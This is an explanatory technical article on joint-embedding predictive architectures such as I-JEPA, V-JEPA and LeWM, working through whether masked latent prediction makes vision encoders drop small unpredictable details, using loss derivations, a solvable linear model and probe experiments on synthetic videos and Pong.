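# What masked latent prediction discards, and whether small signs of danger are among it

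## What is masked latent prediction, and what does it mean for it to discard something?

Masked latent prediction is a way of training a computer vision model on unlabelled images or video. The training program hides part of a picture, and the model uses what is still visible to predict the hidden part's embedding rather than its pixels. The embedding is the vector of numbers the model itself uses to represent that part, and "latent" refers to this internal representation. The computer scientist Yann LeCun set out the general design in 2022 and called it the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have since built versions for images (I-JEPA) and video (V-JEPA).

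The main argument for the method is that it lets a model ignore some of what a camera records, since no model can predict all of it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A model that must reproduce pixels has to use capacity on the grass, while a model that predicts embeddings can leave it out. Leaving out grass is an advantage, but leaving out a hairline crack in a saw blade, a hand a few centimetres from the teeth, or oil on the floor may not be. The same group's robot controller, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans from embeddings of the camera image and never from the image itself, so it cannot use anything missing from the embeddings.

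Whether such models leave out small signs of danger depends on what one means by leaving out, and following the training closely helps show why.

### One training step of I-JEPA

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023) introduced I-JEPA, which has a context encoder, a target encoder and a smaller predictor. All three are vision transformers, networks that treat an image as a list of patches and compute each patch's representation using information from all the others.

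The step begins with a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which the program cuts into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The target encoder processes all of them and returns one embedding per patch. The program then chooses what to hide by drawing four rectangular target blocks at random, each covering 15 to 20% of the image, and keeps the embeddings inside them as the targets. Because the target encoder processes the whole picture before anything is hidden, each target embedding can carry information about the surroundings of its patch as well as the patch itself.

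To form the context, the program selects one square block covering 85 to 100% of the image and removes every patch that falls inside a target block. On average, about a quarter of the patches remain, and the context encoder processes only these.

The predictor then takes the context embeddings together with a "mask token" for every patch that it has to fill in. A mask token is a learned vector, the same for all patches, to which the program adds a code for the patch's position. The predictor thus has the location of the missing patch but no information about its content other than what the context supplies. It runs once for each target block and returns a predicted embedding for each patch in the block. The loss compares predictions with targets:

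$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_{y_j} - s_{y_j} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of target blocks (four), $B_i$ is the set of patches in block $i$, $s_{y_j}$ is the target encoder's embedding of patch $j$ of the image $y$, and $\hat{s}_{y_j}$ is the predictor's output for that patch. The double bars with the raised 2 stand for the squared distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their components.

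Gradient descent now adjusts the weights of the predictor and of the context encoder so as to lower $L$. It leaves the target encoder alone. That network's weights, written $\theta'$, instead trail behind the context encoder's weights $\theta$ as a moving average, which *DT-JEPA* (2026) writes as

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, say, every weight of the target encoder moves one hundredth of the way towards its counterpart. Then the next images come in and the step repeats.

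### Video, and the contrast with pixels

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) apply the procedure to video with V-JEPA, in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*. The model takes clips of 16 frames, about three seconds long, cut into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that span two consecutive frames. A clip at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,568 of these blocks, or tokens, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers in the version that *PriVi* (2025) applies to footage of primates. The masks hide the same region in every frame, because otherwise the model could fill a hole in one frame by copying from the next. On average, they hide about 90% of the clip. Bardes and colleagues also replace the squared distance with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, because they found it more stable.

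Both models have successors. V-JEPA 2 keeps the masked objective but scales up the data to more than a million hours of video and the encoder to a billion parameters. In March 2026, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the loss to the visible patches. It still seems to be the newest model in the line, since *CascadeJEPA* (2026), from November, lists nothing later. Variants of the design keep appearing. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces I-JEPA's single fixed prediction with a probabilistic one, and the Italian news article *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes H-JEPA, a stack of JEPAs in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below.

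The usual comparison is with the masked autoencoder, or MAE. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that also hides random patches and runs the encoder on the visible ones only. Its light decoder outputs the missing pixels rather than embeddings, as I-JEPA's predictor does. An MAE needs no target encoder because the image supplies the targets. He and colleagues hide 75% of the patches, enough that the model cannot simply extend the neighbouring texture into the gap, and they drop the decoder after training.

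### Collapse

That last difference creates a problem for JEPAs that MAEs do not have. An MAE's targets are pixels, which the encoder cannot change. In a JEPA, the training that improves the predictions also shapes the targets, and the encoder can easily make them predictable by giving every image the same embedding. The predictor then outputs that one vector and the loss falls to zero, but the embedding contains no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse.

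The guard in I-JEPA and V-JEPA is the asymmetry between the two encoders. A "stop-gradient" on the target side means that gradient descent treats the targets as fixed and cannot lower the loss by moving them towards the predictions. The targets change only through the moving average, which shifts them slowly. Bardes and colleagues give a partial argument for why this works. If the predictor is always close to the best possible one for the current encoder, the encoder can reduce the error only by capturing more of the visible video, which narrows down what the hidden part could be. A slow target should help keep the predictor close to its best. They present this as a hypothesis and derive it for a simplified case with one-dimensional embeddings.

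Other models add a penalty on the spread of the embeddings. Two earlier methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, constrain the variance of the embedding's components and the covariance between them. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a regulariser called SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto many random directions and penalises each projection for deviating from a standard bell curve. This penalty excludes a collapsed encoder, whose embeddings have no spread in any direction, so LeVJEPA can do without the stop-gradient, the target encoder and even the predictor. (LeVJEPA is related to masked prediction but is not strictly an example of it. It pulls together summary embeddings of different crops of one clip, after dropping 95% of the tokens from each.) *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) applies a similar constraint to a model for robot control.

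These guards rule out an encoder that keeps nothing, but they don't ensure that it keeps any particular detail. An encoder's embeddings can be widely spread out and capture the bench, the saw and the direction of the light, yet miss a crack in the blade.

Researchers can't tell what an encoder has kept from the training loss either. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of these models on surgical video, points out that the loss can fall while the embeddings get no better for any practical purpose, because the space in which the loss measures distance changes during training. Collapse is the extreme case, in which a useless encoder achieves a perfect loss. To find out what an encoder has kept, researchers freeze its weights and train a small classifier or regressor, called a probe, to recover some feature of the image from the embeddings.

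### Four ways to lose a crack

Statements about what JEPAs discard tend to be imprecise. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), for example, describes joint-embedding methods as keeping predictable structure "while discarding some pixel-level detail", but does not specify which part of the system discards it or how one would notice. "Discarding" could mean at least four different things.

Suppose a photograph shows a handsaw lying in sawdust on a workbench, with a hairline crack running from the root of one tooth into the blade.

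Suppose that during training a target block covers the cracked half of a saw blade. From the handle, the bench and the other half of the saw, the predictor can infer that the block contains more blade, with teeth, at a particular angle. Nothing in view points to a crack, so the crack is *unpredicted*, meaning that the prediction does not include it. To turn predictions back into pictures, Assran, Duval and colleagues trained a separate generative model on the averaged output of I-JEPA's predictor and drew several samples for each hidden region. Whatever the samples had in common must have been in the prediction, and this included things like the back of a bird or the top of a car, in the correct pose. Fine detail and background varied from sample to sample, so they conclude that the predictor discards them. This conclusion is fair, although averaging over patches may itself have blurred something,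 but it applies to the predictor. Bardes and colleagues made similar pictures for V-JEPA, also giving the generative model only the predicted embeddings.

An encoder's output can still represent a crack that the model failed to predict, because registering a visible crack is a separate ability from guessing that a hidden blade has one. The mask kept the crack from the context encoder for one training step, and the target encoder received the whole photograph in that same step. Nothing is masked after training. *A Review on Objective-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that an MAE's encoder then works on full sets of patches, and the same is true of a JEPA encoder in ordinary use.

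The crack is *unencoded* if the encoder returns the same embeddings for the cracked saw as for an identical saw without the crack. No probe of any size can then tell the two apart, because it receives the same input for both. Exact equality will be rare in a network that computes with continuous numbers, so in practice the crack is effectively unencoded if the change it makes to the embeddings is too small to distinguish from the variation due to lighting, camera angle and sawdust.

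The relevant test here is a flexible probe trained on plenty of labelled examples, and its success is stronger evidence than its failure. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the embedding encodes the crack, provided that the cracked saws in the data are not also the rusty ones. If it fails, the embedding may not encode the crack, or the probe may have been too simple or the examples too few. Failure counts for more when the same probe, trained on the same examples, succeeds on another encoder's embeddings.

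A crack can also be *encoded but hard to read*. The standard simple test is a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the embedding's components, and the JEPA loss doesn't require the encoder to arrange its information so that such a sum can recover it. Bardes and colleagues read out a single frozen V-JEPA encoder in two ways, by averaging all its tokens and with an attentive probe, a small network that learns which tokens to weight for the task. On Kinetics-400, a test of recognising human actions, accuracy was 56.7% with averaging and 73.7% with the attentive probe. On Something-Something v2, which depends on motion, it was 50.1% and 66.2%. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so they already contained the information that raised accuracy by 16 or 17 points. Kuhn and colleagues conclude more generally that an attentive probe tests the information content of an embedding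 rather than its linear geometry.

The effect could well be worse for a crack than for an action that fills the frame. If the crack touches one patch out of 196, averaging reduces that patch's contribution to about half a percent of the total. A negative result can therefore reflect the probe used rather than a lack of information in the model. Mur-Labadia and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 with a single linear layer and concluded that local information is "not easily extractable" from it, but they do not claim that the information is gone.

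The last possibility is that the crack is *lost to resolution*, which has nothing to do with prediction. If the original photograph is 4,000 pixels on a side and the crack is 3 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels on a side leaves the crack about a sixth of a pixel wide, and each 16-pixel patch covers a square about 286 original pixels on a side. At best, the crack survives as a faint darkening along a line, which noise or image compression can easily hide. An MAE or a fully supervised classifier would lose it too. One can test for this by training a classifier directly on the shrunken pictures, or by giving the same encoder a close-up of the blade and checking whether the crack can then be detected from its output.

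Benchmark gains from larger inputs are weaker evidence that resolution helps than they seem. Assran, Bardes and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's input resolution from 256 to 384 pixels late in training, and its average score rose. But they also lengthened the clips from 16 to 64 frames in the same stage, so the gain can't be attributed to resolution alone. Even at 384 pixels, the crack in the saw would be less than a third of a pixel wide.

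## Why would predicting embeddings make a model drop unpredictable detail?

In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports that LeCun uses a pen balanced on a hand to show why a model can't predict everything a camera records. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall once the hand lets go, but no one can predict which way it will fall or the value of every pixel in the next frame. LeCun says that training a system to predict all of that means training it "to do something that's impossible".

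LeCun's 2022 proposal therefore has the model predict embeddings instead of pixels. Meta AI's summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), compares this with driving, where a driver may need to anticipate other cars but not the position of individual leaves by the road. According to the summary, the target encoder "may choose to drop information about y that is difficult to predict", where y is the part of the input to be predicted. The predictor then never has to supply that information.

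The models' developers first wrote only that a model may drop such detail, and later that it does. In the I-JEPA paper, Assran, Duval and colleagues write that "unnecessary pixel-level details are potentially eliminated" from the targets. Bardes and colleagues claim that V-JEPA has the flexibility to eliminate "irrelevant or unpredictable pixel-level details". According to Assran, Bardes and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 learns the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, "while ignoring unpredictable details". AMI Labs, LeCun's company, describes the models it is developing in almost the same terms.

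### Unpredictable, low-level, irrelevant

These statements also mix two claims, that the model drops unpredictable detail and that it drops low-level detail. The spacing of a saw's teeth is low-level but easy to predict from the visible teeth. A hand is not a low-level detail, but whether there is one behind the mask is often unpredictable.

The mathematics below supports only the claim about unpredictable detail. It applies to low-level detail only to the extent that the detail can't be predicted from the visible part of the picture. I-JEPA's masks probably make much of it unpredictable. A target block covers 29 to 39 patches, so a patch in the middle of a squarish block is two or three patches from anything visible, which is too far to predict most fine texture exactly. Assran, Duval and colleagues chose large blocks to push the embeddings towards what they call semantic features.

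In the I-JEPA paper, the model did better at counting objects and estimating depth than methods that train an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one image. This suggests that I-JEPA avoids a wholesale loss of low-level information. The evidence is modest because the alterations include cropping, rescaling and changes of colour, so the rival methods learn to disregard some of what these tasks need. Depth and object counts are also much coarser than a hairline crack.

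Calling unpredictable detail "irrelevant" adds a further assumption, because nothing in the loss measures relevance. The assumption works well for leaves by the road. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, correctly say that a decision usually requires only the details relevant to the task, but masked pretraining has no task. *AVL-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models for control, objects that how predictable information is need not match how causally relevant it is for control. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the same objection as a proposition that an internal state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect which action is best.

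### What the squared error rewards

Take a single hidden patch and hold its target embedding $s_y$ fixed for the moment. The predictor $g$ receives the context embedding $s_x$ and returns one vector, $g(s_x)$. Many different patches could be behind the mask in the same context, so $s_y$ varies even when $s_x$ does not. The average squared error for a given context splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_y - g(s_x)\rVert^2 \,\big|\, s_x\big] = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[s_y \mid s_x] - g(s_x)\big\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(s_y \mid s_x)$$

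$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, the vertical bar means "given", and the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its components. The predictor affects only the first part, which disappears when $g(s_x)$ equals the conditional mean, the average of all the target embeddings that could occur in this context. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives this as the best possible deterministic prediction for a fixed target. The loss that remains is the conditional variance, averaged over contexts:

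$$L_{\min} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(s_y \mid s_x)\big]$$

The same formula applies to pixels. Suppose that a hidden pixel is black (0) half the time and white (1) half the time, and that nothing visible indicates which. The best single guess is mid-grey, with an average squared error of 0.25. Dawid and LeCun describe this blur in image models that have to make one prediction and so output the average of all the possible ones. A model that predicts pixels can never remove this error, because the image fixes the target. If the target is an embedding, the encoder can remove the error completely by returning the same value for black and white, which means it no longer represents the pixel's colour.

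V-JEPA's L1 loss still gives the encoder an incentive to drop unpredictable detail. Bardes and colleagues show that the best prediction under this loss is the conditional median, and the remaining loss is the typical deviation from it. Suppose that one component of the embedding is 1 for a cracked patch and 0 otherwise, and that one hidden patch in a hundred is cracked, with nothing in the context to indicate which. The mean is 0.01, which would leave a faint trace of a crack in every prediction, but the median is 0, which leaves none. The remaining loss is only about 0.01 in either case, so an encoder gains very little by dropping such a rare feature, unless something forces that component to vary more.

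### Two features and room for one

If lowering conditional variance were the only goal, the best encoder would drop everything and collapse. Guards against collapse prevent this, and the simplest one to calculate with requires the embedding to have a variance of one.

Imagine a scene with two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each of variance one. From one step to the next, $a$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value and $b$ a correlation of 0.1. The embedding is a single number of variance one, and the predictor uses its present value to predict the next. For a quantity of unit variance and step-to-step correlation $\rho$, the best linear prediction is $\rho$ times the present value, and the error is $1-\rho^2$. (If the features follow a bell curve, no other prediction does better.)

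An encoder that puts only $a$ in the embedding has a loss of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while one that puts only $b$ there has a loss of $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. If the embedding mixes the two, with $b$ accounting for a tenth of its variance and $a$ for the rest, the correlation falls to 0.82 and the loss rises to 0.33. With equal shares, the loss is 0.75. The loss is therefore lowest when the embedding encodes only $a$.

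In masked prediction, the correlation is between the visible and hidden regions instead of between one moment and the next, but the arithmetic is the same. It is also the same whatever $b$ represents, whether drifting sawdust or the distance between a hand and the blade.

### From the loss to the trained model

The argument so far concerns which embedding has the lowest loss. Training may not find that embedding, and for I-JEPA and V-JEPA there is less reason to expect that it will than there first appears.

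The example assumed that training can reshape the target, but in these two models the stop-gradient prevents gradient descent from removing $b$ from the target. Gradient descent does change the context encoder, but no single training step rewards it for discarding information about a crack. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which describes an earlier image method with the same two safeguards, a stop-gradient and a moving average, explains that when the predictor is optimal, a change that only discards information on the context side cannot lower the conditional variance of the target.

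Bardes and colleagues' argument about collapse rests on the same reasoning. They argue that the encoder must capture more of the video to reduce the error. This is consistent with the claim that the encoder ignores unpredictable details if "more" means more of what helps to predict the targets, since keeping anything else does not reduce the loss.

Detail has to be lost passively, when training does nothing to preserve it. The context encoder has limited capacity, and the usual training recipe includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't help with prediction. If a visible feature doesn't help predict hidden regions, the encoder's response to it can fade. The moving average then carries this change over to the target encoder. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* starts its moving average at $\alpha = 0.996$ and raises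 it towards 1 during training. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.996 and the context encoder's weight on some feature dropped permanently to zero, the target encoder's weight would halve in about 173 steps and be below 2% of its old value after 1,000. The targets would then hardly contain the feature, so training would put even less pressure on the context encoder to recover it.

The moving average can also help preserve the feature. *Bootstrap your own latent* emphasises that the average carries what the context encoder has captured into the targets. Suppose a crack runs across the edge of a mask. As long as the target embeddings encode cracks at all, the visible part helps predict the hidden part, so training rewards the context encoder for representing the crack. Such a feature could sustain itself throughout training.

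Whether the model drops unpredictable detail depends on the course of training as well as on the loss. *Bootstrap your own latent* notes that the target's updates do not follow the gradient of the loss, so there is no prior reason to expect its method to end at a minimum of that loss. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) analyses a linear JEPA as a coupled dynamical system, in which the gradient updates and the moving average interact. Such a system might settle at the low-loss embedding in the two-feature example, but the example can't establish that it does.

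The other complication is that an embedding with enough room can keep unpredictable detail. Suppose the encoder in the example has a second dimension, and that, to prevent collapse, the embedding must have unit variance in every direction. The encoder then can't store $a$ twice, and if it can only form weighted sums of $a$ and $b$, it has to include both. The loss is $0.19 + 0.99 = 1.18$ however it mixes them, and the embedding contains the unpredictable feature, $b$, in full.

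LeCun's design contains this conflict. According to Meta AI's summary, its training criteria include making each embedding maximally informative about its own input, which favours keeping $b$, and making the target's embedding maximally predictable from the context's, which favours dropping $b$. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are one way to enforce the first criterion, but I-JEPA and V-JEPA have no such penalties.

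A more flexible encoder can get around the constraint by filling the second dimension with another function of $a$. If $a$ follows a bell curve, $(a^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ has unit variance, is uncorrelated with $a$ and has a step-to-step correlation of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Its loss is $1 - 0.81^2 \approx 0.34$, compared with 0.99 for $b$, so the total falls from 1.18 to 0.53. Higher powers of $a$, suitably adjusted, also work, and the $n$th has a correlation of $0.9^n$. This stays above 0.1 up to $n = 21$, so in principle the encoder could fill 21 dimensions with functions of $a$ before $b$ gave a lower loss.

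A real network may not be nearly flexible enough to do this, and some guards make it harder. SIGReg, for instance, requires a bell curve in every direction, and $(a^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ does not have one. Still, a large embedding does not guarantee that an unpredictable feature will be included. *Predictive Closure* (2026), whose proofs concern which features the embedding includes, says that within the enforced distribution the objective does not specify what the embedding should contain.

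The objective therefore allows an encoder to omit unpredictable detail and favours encoders that do, but it does not guarantee the omission. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds an experiment with LeWM, a JEPA world model that uses SIGReg. Random noise in parts of the background irrelevant to the task cut the model's average planning success from 86% to 67%, so the noise evidently affected planning even though it was unpredictable. This result is more about robustness than about what training discards, since an encoder can learn to ignore only the kinds of noise it meets in training. But it does show that one can't assume a JEPA filters out everything unpredictable.

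### The latent variable

LeCun's design has a second way to handle uncertainty, which would let the encoder keep more detail. The predictor receives the context embedding and a latent variable $z$, which is meant to carry the information in the target embedding that the context cannot determine. For a fixed context, varying $z$ produces different predictions that together cover the plausible outcomes. In the saw blade example, one value of $z$ could represent an intact blade behind the mask and another a cracked one. The target embedding could then include the crack and still be predictable from the context and $z$ together.

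In the two-feature example, even a small $z$ makes the pressure to leave out $b$ much weaker. If $z$ is a single bit indicating whether the next value of the embedding will be above or below its best prediction from the context, it removes about 64% of the remaining variance for bell-shaped features. The loss for encoding $b$ falls from 0.99 to 0.36, and the loss for encoding $a$ from 0.19 to 0.07. Encoding $a$, the predictable feature, still gives the lower loss, but the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.29.

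If $z$ could hold as much information as the target embedding, the predictor could read the answer off $z$ and ignore the context. Meta AI therefore lists a further training criterion, that the predictor should use as little information from $z$ as possible. Making $z$ discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy can enforce this. With so little capacity, $z$ may encode the sawdust instead of the crack.

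In I-JEPA and V-JEPA, the input $z$ is only the mask token with its position code. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* finds the same in every earlier version of the design it reviews. Two randomise the positional part, but none models a distribution over the content. The paper gives the example of a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky, where the hidden region might equally well contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal, and its position doesn't determine which. The paper's own model makes $z$ a random variable for the content. It is one of several stochastic predictors that might help an encoder keep information about such objects.

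I-JEPA and V-JEPA have no $z$ for content, so they have to make the same prediction for the hydrant, the pedestrian and the signal. As long as the target embeddings distinguish the three, that prediction is a compromise between them, and its difference from the actual target remains in the loss.

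## Which features win when the embedding cannot hold everything?

The two-feature example showed which embedding has the lowest loss, but not whether training reaches it. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, the features the trained encoder keeps depend on how predictable each feature is and how many layers the encoder has.

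### A JEPA one can solve on paper

The model receives two views of the same scene, $x$ and $y$. They could be the visible and hidden parts of a picture, or one video frame and the next. The encoder is a product of $L$ matrices, $\bar W$, with nothing non-linear between them, and the predictor is one more matrix, $V$. The JEPA loss and the corresponding MAE loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V\bar W x - \mathrm{SG}(\bar W)\,y\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V\bar W x - y\rVert^2$$

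where SG is the stop-gradient. The only difference is that the JEPA predicts the encoded $y$ and the MAE predicts $y$ itself. There is no moving average, so the target always uses the encoder's current weights.

Each coordinate of the input is a feature. Its variance is $\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$, and its covariance between the two views is $\lambda_i = \mathbb{E}[y_i x_i]$. The regression coefficient $\rho_i = \lambda_i/\sigma_i^2$ is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $y_i$ from $x_i$. If a feature varies equally in both views, $\rho_i$ equals the correlation in the two-feature example. A noisy feature varies a lot in $x$, but little of that variation carries over to $y$, so its $\rho_i$ is low.

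Now let $w$ be the strength with which the encoder passes on one such feature. Under gradient descent in very small steps, it changes at the rate

$$\text{JEPA: } \dot w = \lambda w^{3-1/L} - \sigma^2 w^3, \qquad \text{MAE: } \dot w = \lambda w^{2-1/L} - \sigma^2 w^3$$

The first term in each equation strengthens the feature and the second weakens it. The JEPA's first term has an extra factor of $w$ because its target contains the feature only as strongly as the encoder already passes it on. At $w = 0.01$, this term is a hundredth of what it is in the MAE.

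Training settles where the two terms cancel:

$$w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{MAE}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

The powers arise because the starting conditions keep the predictor and every encoder layer equally strong on a given feature. In the JEPA, the best prediction is $\rho$ times the encoded feature, so the predictor settles at $\rho$. Each of the $L$ encoder layers then also settles at $\rho$, and together they multiply the feature by $\rho^L$. In the MAE, the encoder and predictor together must multiply the raw feature by $\rho$, so each of the $L+1$ layers settles at $\rho^{1/(L+1)}$.

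With five layers, a JEPA encoder ends up passing on a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ at a strength of 0.59 and one with $\rho = 0.1$ at 0.00001. The MAE passes them on at 0.92 and 0.15. With a single layer, the JEPA's strengths would be 0.9 and 0.1, so most of the suppression comes from depth.

In this noiseless model, a probe could recover a feature with a strength of 0.00001 by multiplying by 100,000, so the feature is encoded but hard to read. In a real network, variation in lighting and camera angle would easily hide a signal that weak. Littwin and colleagues claim only that later users of the embedding may be less likely to rely on such features. Features are suppressed in their model even though the embedding is as wide as the input and has room for all of them.

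### Learning order, and where size comes in

Models trained with the two objectives can also learn features in different orders. Littwin and colleagues first generated data in which features with a higher covariance also had a higher regression coefficient $\rho$, and both models learned the features with the highest covariance first. They then generated data in which features with a higher covariance had a lower $\rho$. The MAE still learned the features with the highest covariance first, but the JEPA started with those with the highest $\rho$. If training stops early, the two models could therefore have learned almost entirely different features.

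The paper's formula for learning time makes this reversal look less dependable. When the starting weights are very small, the time depends mainly on $1/\lambda$ in both models, and $\rho$ has a noticeable effect only in the JEPA's next-largest term. With five layers and a starting strength of 0.00001, a feature with $\rho = 0.5$ takes about 13% longer to learn than one with $\rho = 0.9$ and the same covariance. A slightly higher covariance for the slower feature would cancel that delay. The effect of $\rho$ grows with depth and with larger starting weights, but the difference in final strengths is more dependable.

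Neither the final strengths nor the learning times mention size directly. It enters when the theory is applied to video. In the simplest case, each frame is a sum of fixed patterns whose brightness fluctuates over time, plus noise. For a pattern $v$ with a frame-to-frame correlation of $\gamma$ and noise of variance $n^2$,

$$\lambda = \gamma\lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2}{n^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}$$

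Here $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the sum of the pattern's squared pixel values, which grows with its area and contrast.

Suppose a crack covers 20 pixels and a moving robot arm covers 5,000 at the same contrast, so that $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 20 for the crack and 5,000 for the arm. The crack has a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next, and the arm has 0.5. Without noise, these are also their regression coefficients, and a five-layer JEPA encoder ends up passing on the crack at 0.95 and the arm at 0.03, even though the crack is 250 times smaller. However, the crack takes more than a hundred times as long to learn because its covariance is so low.

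Noise can reverse the outcome. If $n^2$ is 100 for both patterns, the crack's regression coefficient falls to 0.165 while the arm's hardly changes, and the final strengths become 0.0001 for the crack and 0.03 for the arm. In this theory, a small feature is learned slowly, but its final encoding is weakened only if the feature is also faint compared with the noise.

This analysis depends on three strong assumptions: the encoder and predictor are linear, training starts from small weights already aligned with the features, and each feature in $x$ predicts only its own counterpart in $y$. The assumption about initial weights seems to matter least, since deep linear networks with ordinary random weights learned features in the predicted order. Littwin and colleagues consider the third assumption stronger and expect real data to depart from it significantly. *Predictive Closure* examines what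 changes when features help predict one another. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) applies the result to a model of brain recordings and rightly describes this as a transfer of the linear analysis, not a theorem about its own encoder.

### A dot on a distracting background

Experiments with non-linear networks had already found something similar. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal, Jyothir and colleagues (2022) trained JEPAs on 17-frame videos of a single dot moving around a square, and gave the predictor the dot's exact displacement at every step. The background was either random noise or a small photograph. In some videos it changed in every frame, and in others it stayed fixed and differed only between videos.

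They tested two JEPAs that prevent collapse in different ways. One used VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, and the other used SimCLR, a contrastive method that pushes the embeddings of different examples apart. They compared these mainly with a model trained to reconstruct the pixels. They trained each model on a million sequences, then trained a linear probe on 300,000 sequences to recover the dot's position and tested it on 10,000 others.

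When the background changed in every frame, all the methods located the dot well. The JEPAs coped with brighter noise without changes to their training settings, while reconstruction did much worse unless the researchers retuned it. When the background was fixed, whether noise or a photograph, both JEPAs failed. Reconstruction still located the dot in every setting up to a noise brightness of 1.5 relative to the dot. The researchers had tuned every method separately for each type and level of noise, so poor settings probably don't explain the JEPAs' failure.

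Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by describing an encoder that copies the background noise into the embedding and ignores the dot, yet brings every term of the loss to zero. The prediction error is zero because the noise is the same in the next frame, so the predictor only has to return its input. The variance penalty is zero because it measures spread across different videos, and each video has its own noise. The covariance penalty is zero because the noise values are independent of one another.

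The dot's next position is predictable too, since the predictor knows both where the dot is and how far it will move. The encoder could therefore keep the dot and still reach a perfect loss, so the explanation shows only that the loss doesn't reward keeping it. A likely reason the background wins is that it supplies enough independent values to fill every dimension of the embedding, and they are trivial to predict. The dot supplies just two coordinates, and the predictor has to learn how to update them.

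The probe results alone can't show what the encoder lost. The model receives only the first frame of a test video and predicts the embeddings of the other 16, and the reported error is an average over all 17. A high error could mean that the encoder never encoded the dot or that the predictor lost it in later frames. Testing the encoder's output separately would show which happened, and a more recent experiment did this.

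### Pong without the ball

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of the video game Pong with a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing score. They trained LeWM, the world model with the SIGReg penalty, on 10 million random episodes. The embedding had 192 dimensions, far more than the six numbers needed to describe the positions and the score. They then trained a non-linear probe on a million samples to recover each position and the score from the embedding of a single frame.

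The table gives the probe's error, scaled so that 0 is perfect and about 1 is no better than always guessing the average. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for better training settings.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWM, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| LeWM with SIGReg applied over time, tuned | 0.022 | 0.972 | 1.002 |
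| LeWM with SIGReg applied over episodes and time together, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With its default settings, LeWM encoded the score almost perfectly but lost the ball and the bats. The same kind of probe recovered the ball quite well from an untrained network, so training caused the ball's loss, not the image resolution or a weak probe.

Karmann and colleagues say that LeWM keeps the score and bats but suppresses the ball, and they regard this as a fundamental limitation rather than a matter of settings. Their own results for Pong only partly support this. Tuning reduced the error for the ball to 0.163, so the probe could account for about 84% of the variation in its position, which is still slightly worse than with the untrained network. The tuned model lost much of the information about the ball in prediction rather than in encoding. Five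 steps ahead, the error in the predictor's output was 0.471 for the ball, but no more than 0.02 for the bats and the score.

The choice of guard against collapse had an even larger effect. SIGReg normally requires the embeddings to be spread out across episodes, and encoding the score can help because it differs between episodes. Requiring the spread over time within each episode instead made the tuned model keep the ball and lose the score. A variant that pooled episodes and time kept everything in Pong. MotionJEPA itself also requires the embeddings of two consecutive frames to predict an embedding of the difference between the frames, so the frame embeddings have to contain whatever moved.

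Why default LeWM left out the ball when it had 192 dimensions to fill is less clear. It may have filled the other dimensions with different functions of the score, which the two-feature example suggested was possible. SIGReg may also have been too weak at its default weight to spread the embedding over all the dimensions. Or the embedding might have come to include the ball with more training. *Understanding Feature Learning Dynamics in Isotropic Regularizers via BHEP Statistics*, a theoretical analysis of penalties that push for equal spread in every direction, finds that the features learned first use up much of the force that drives the learning of the rest. This severely delays the remaining features, although training eventually converges.

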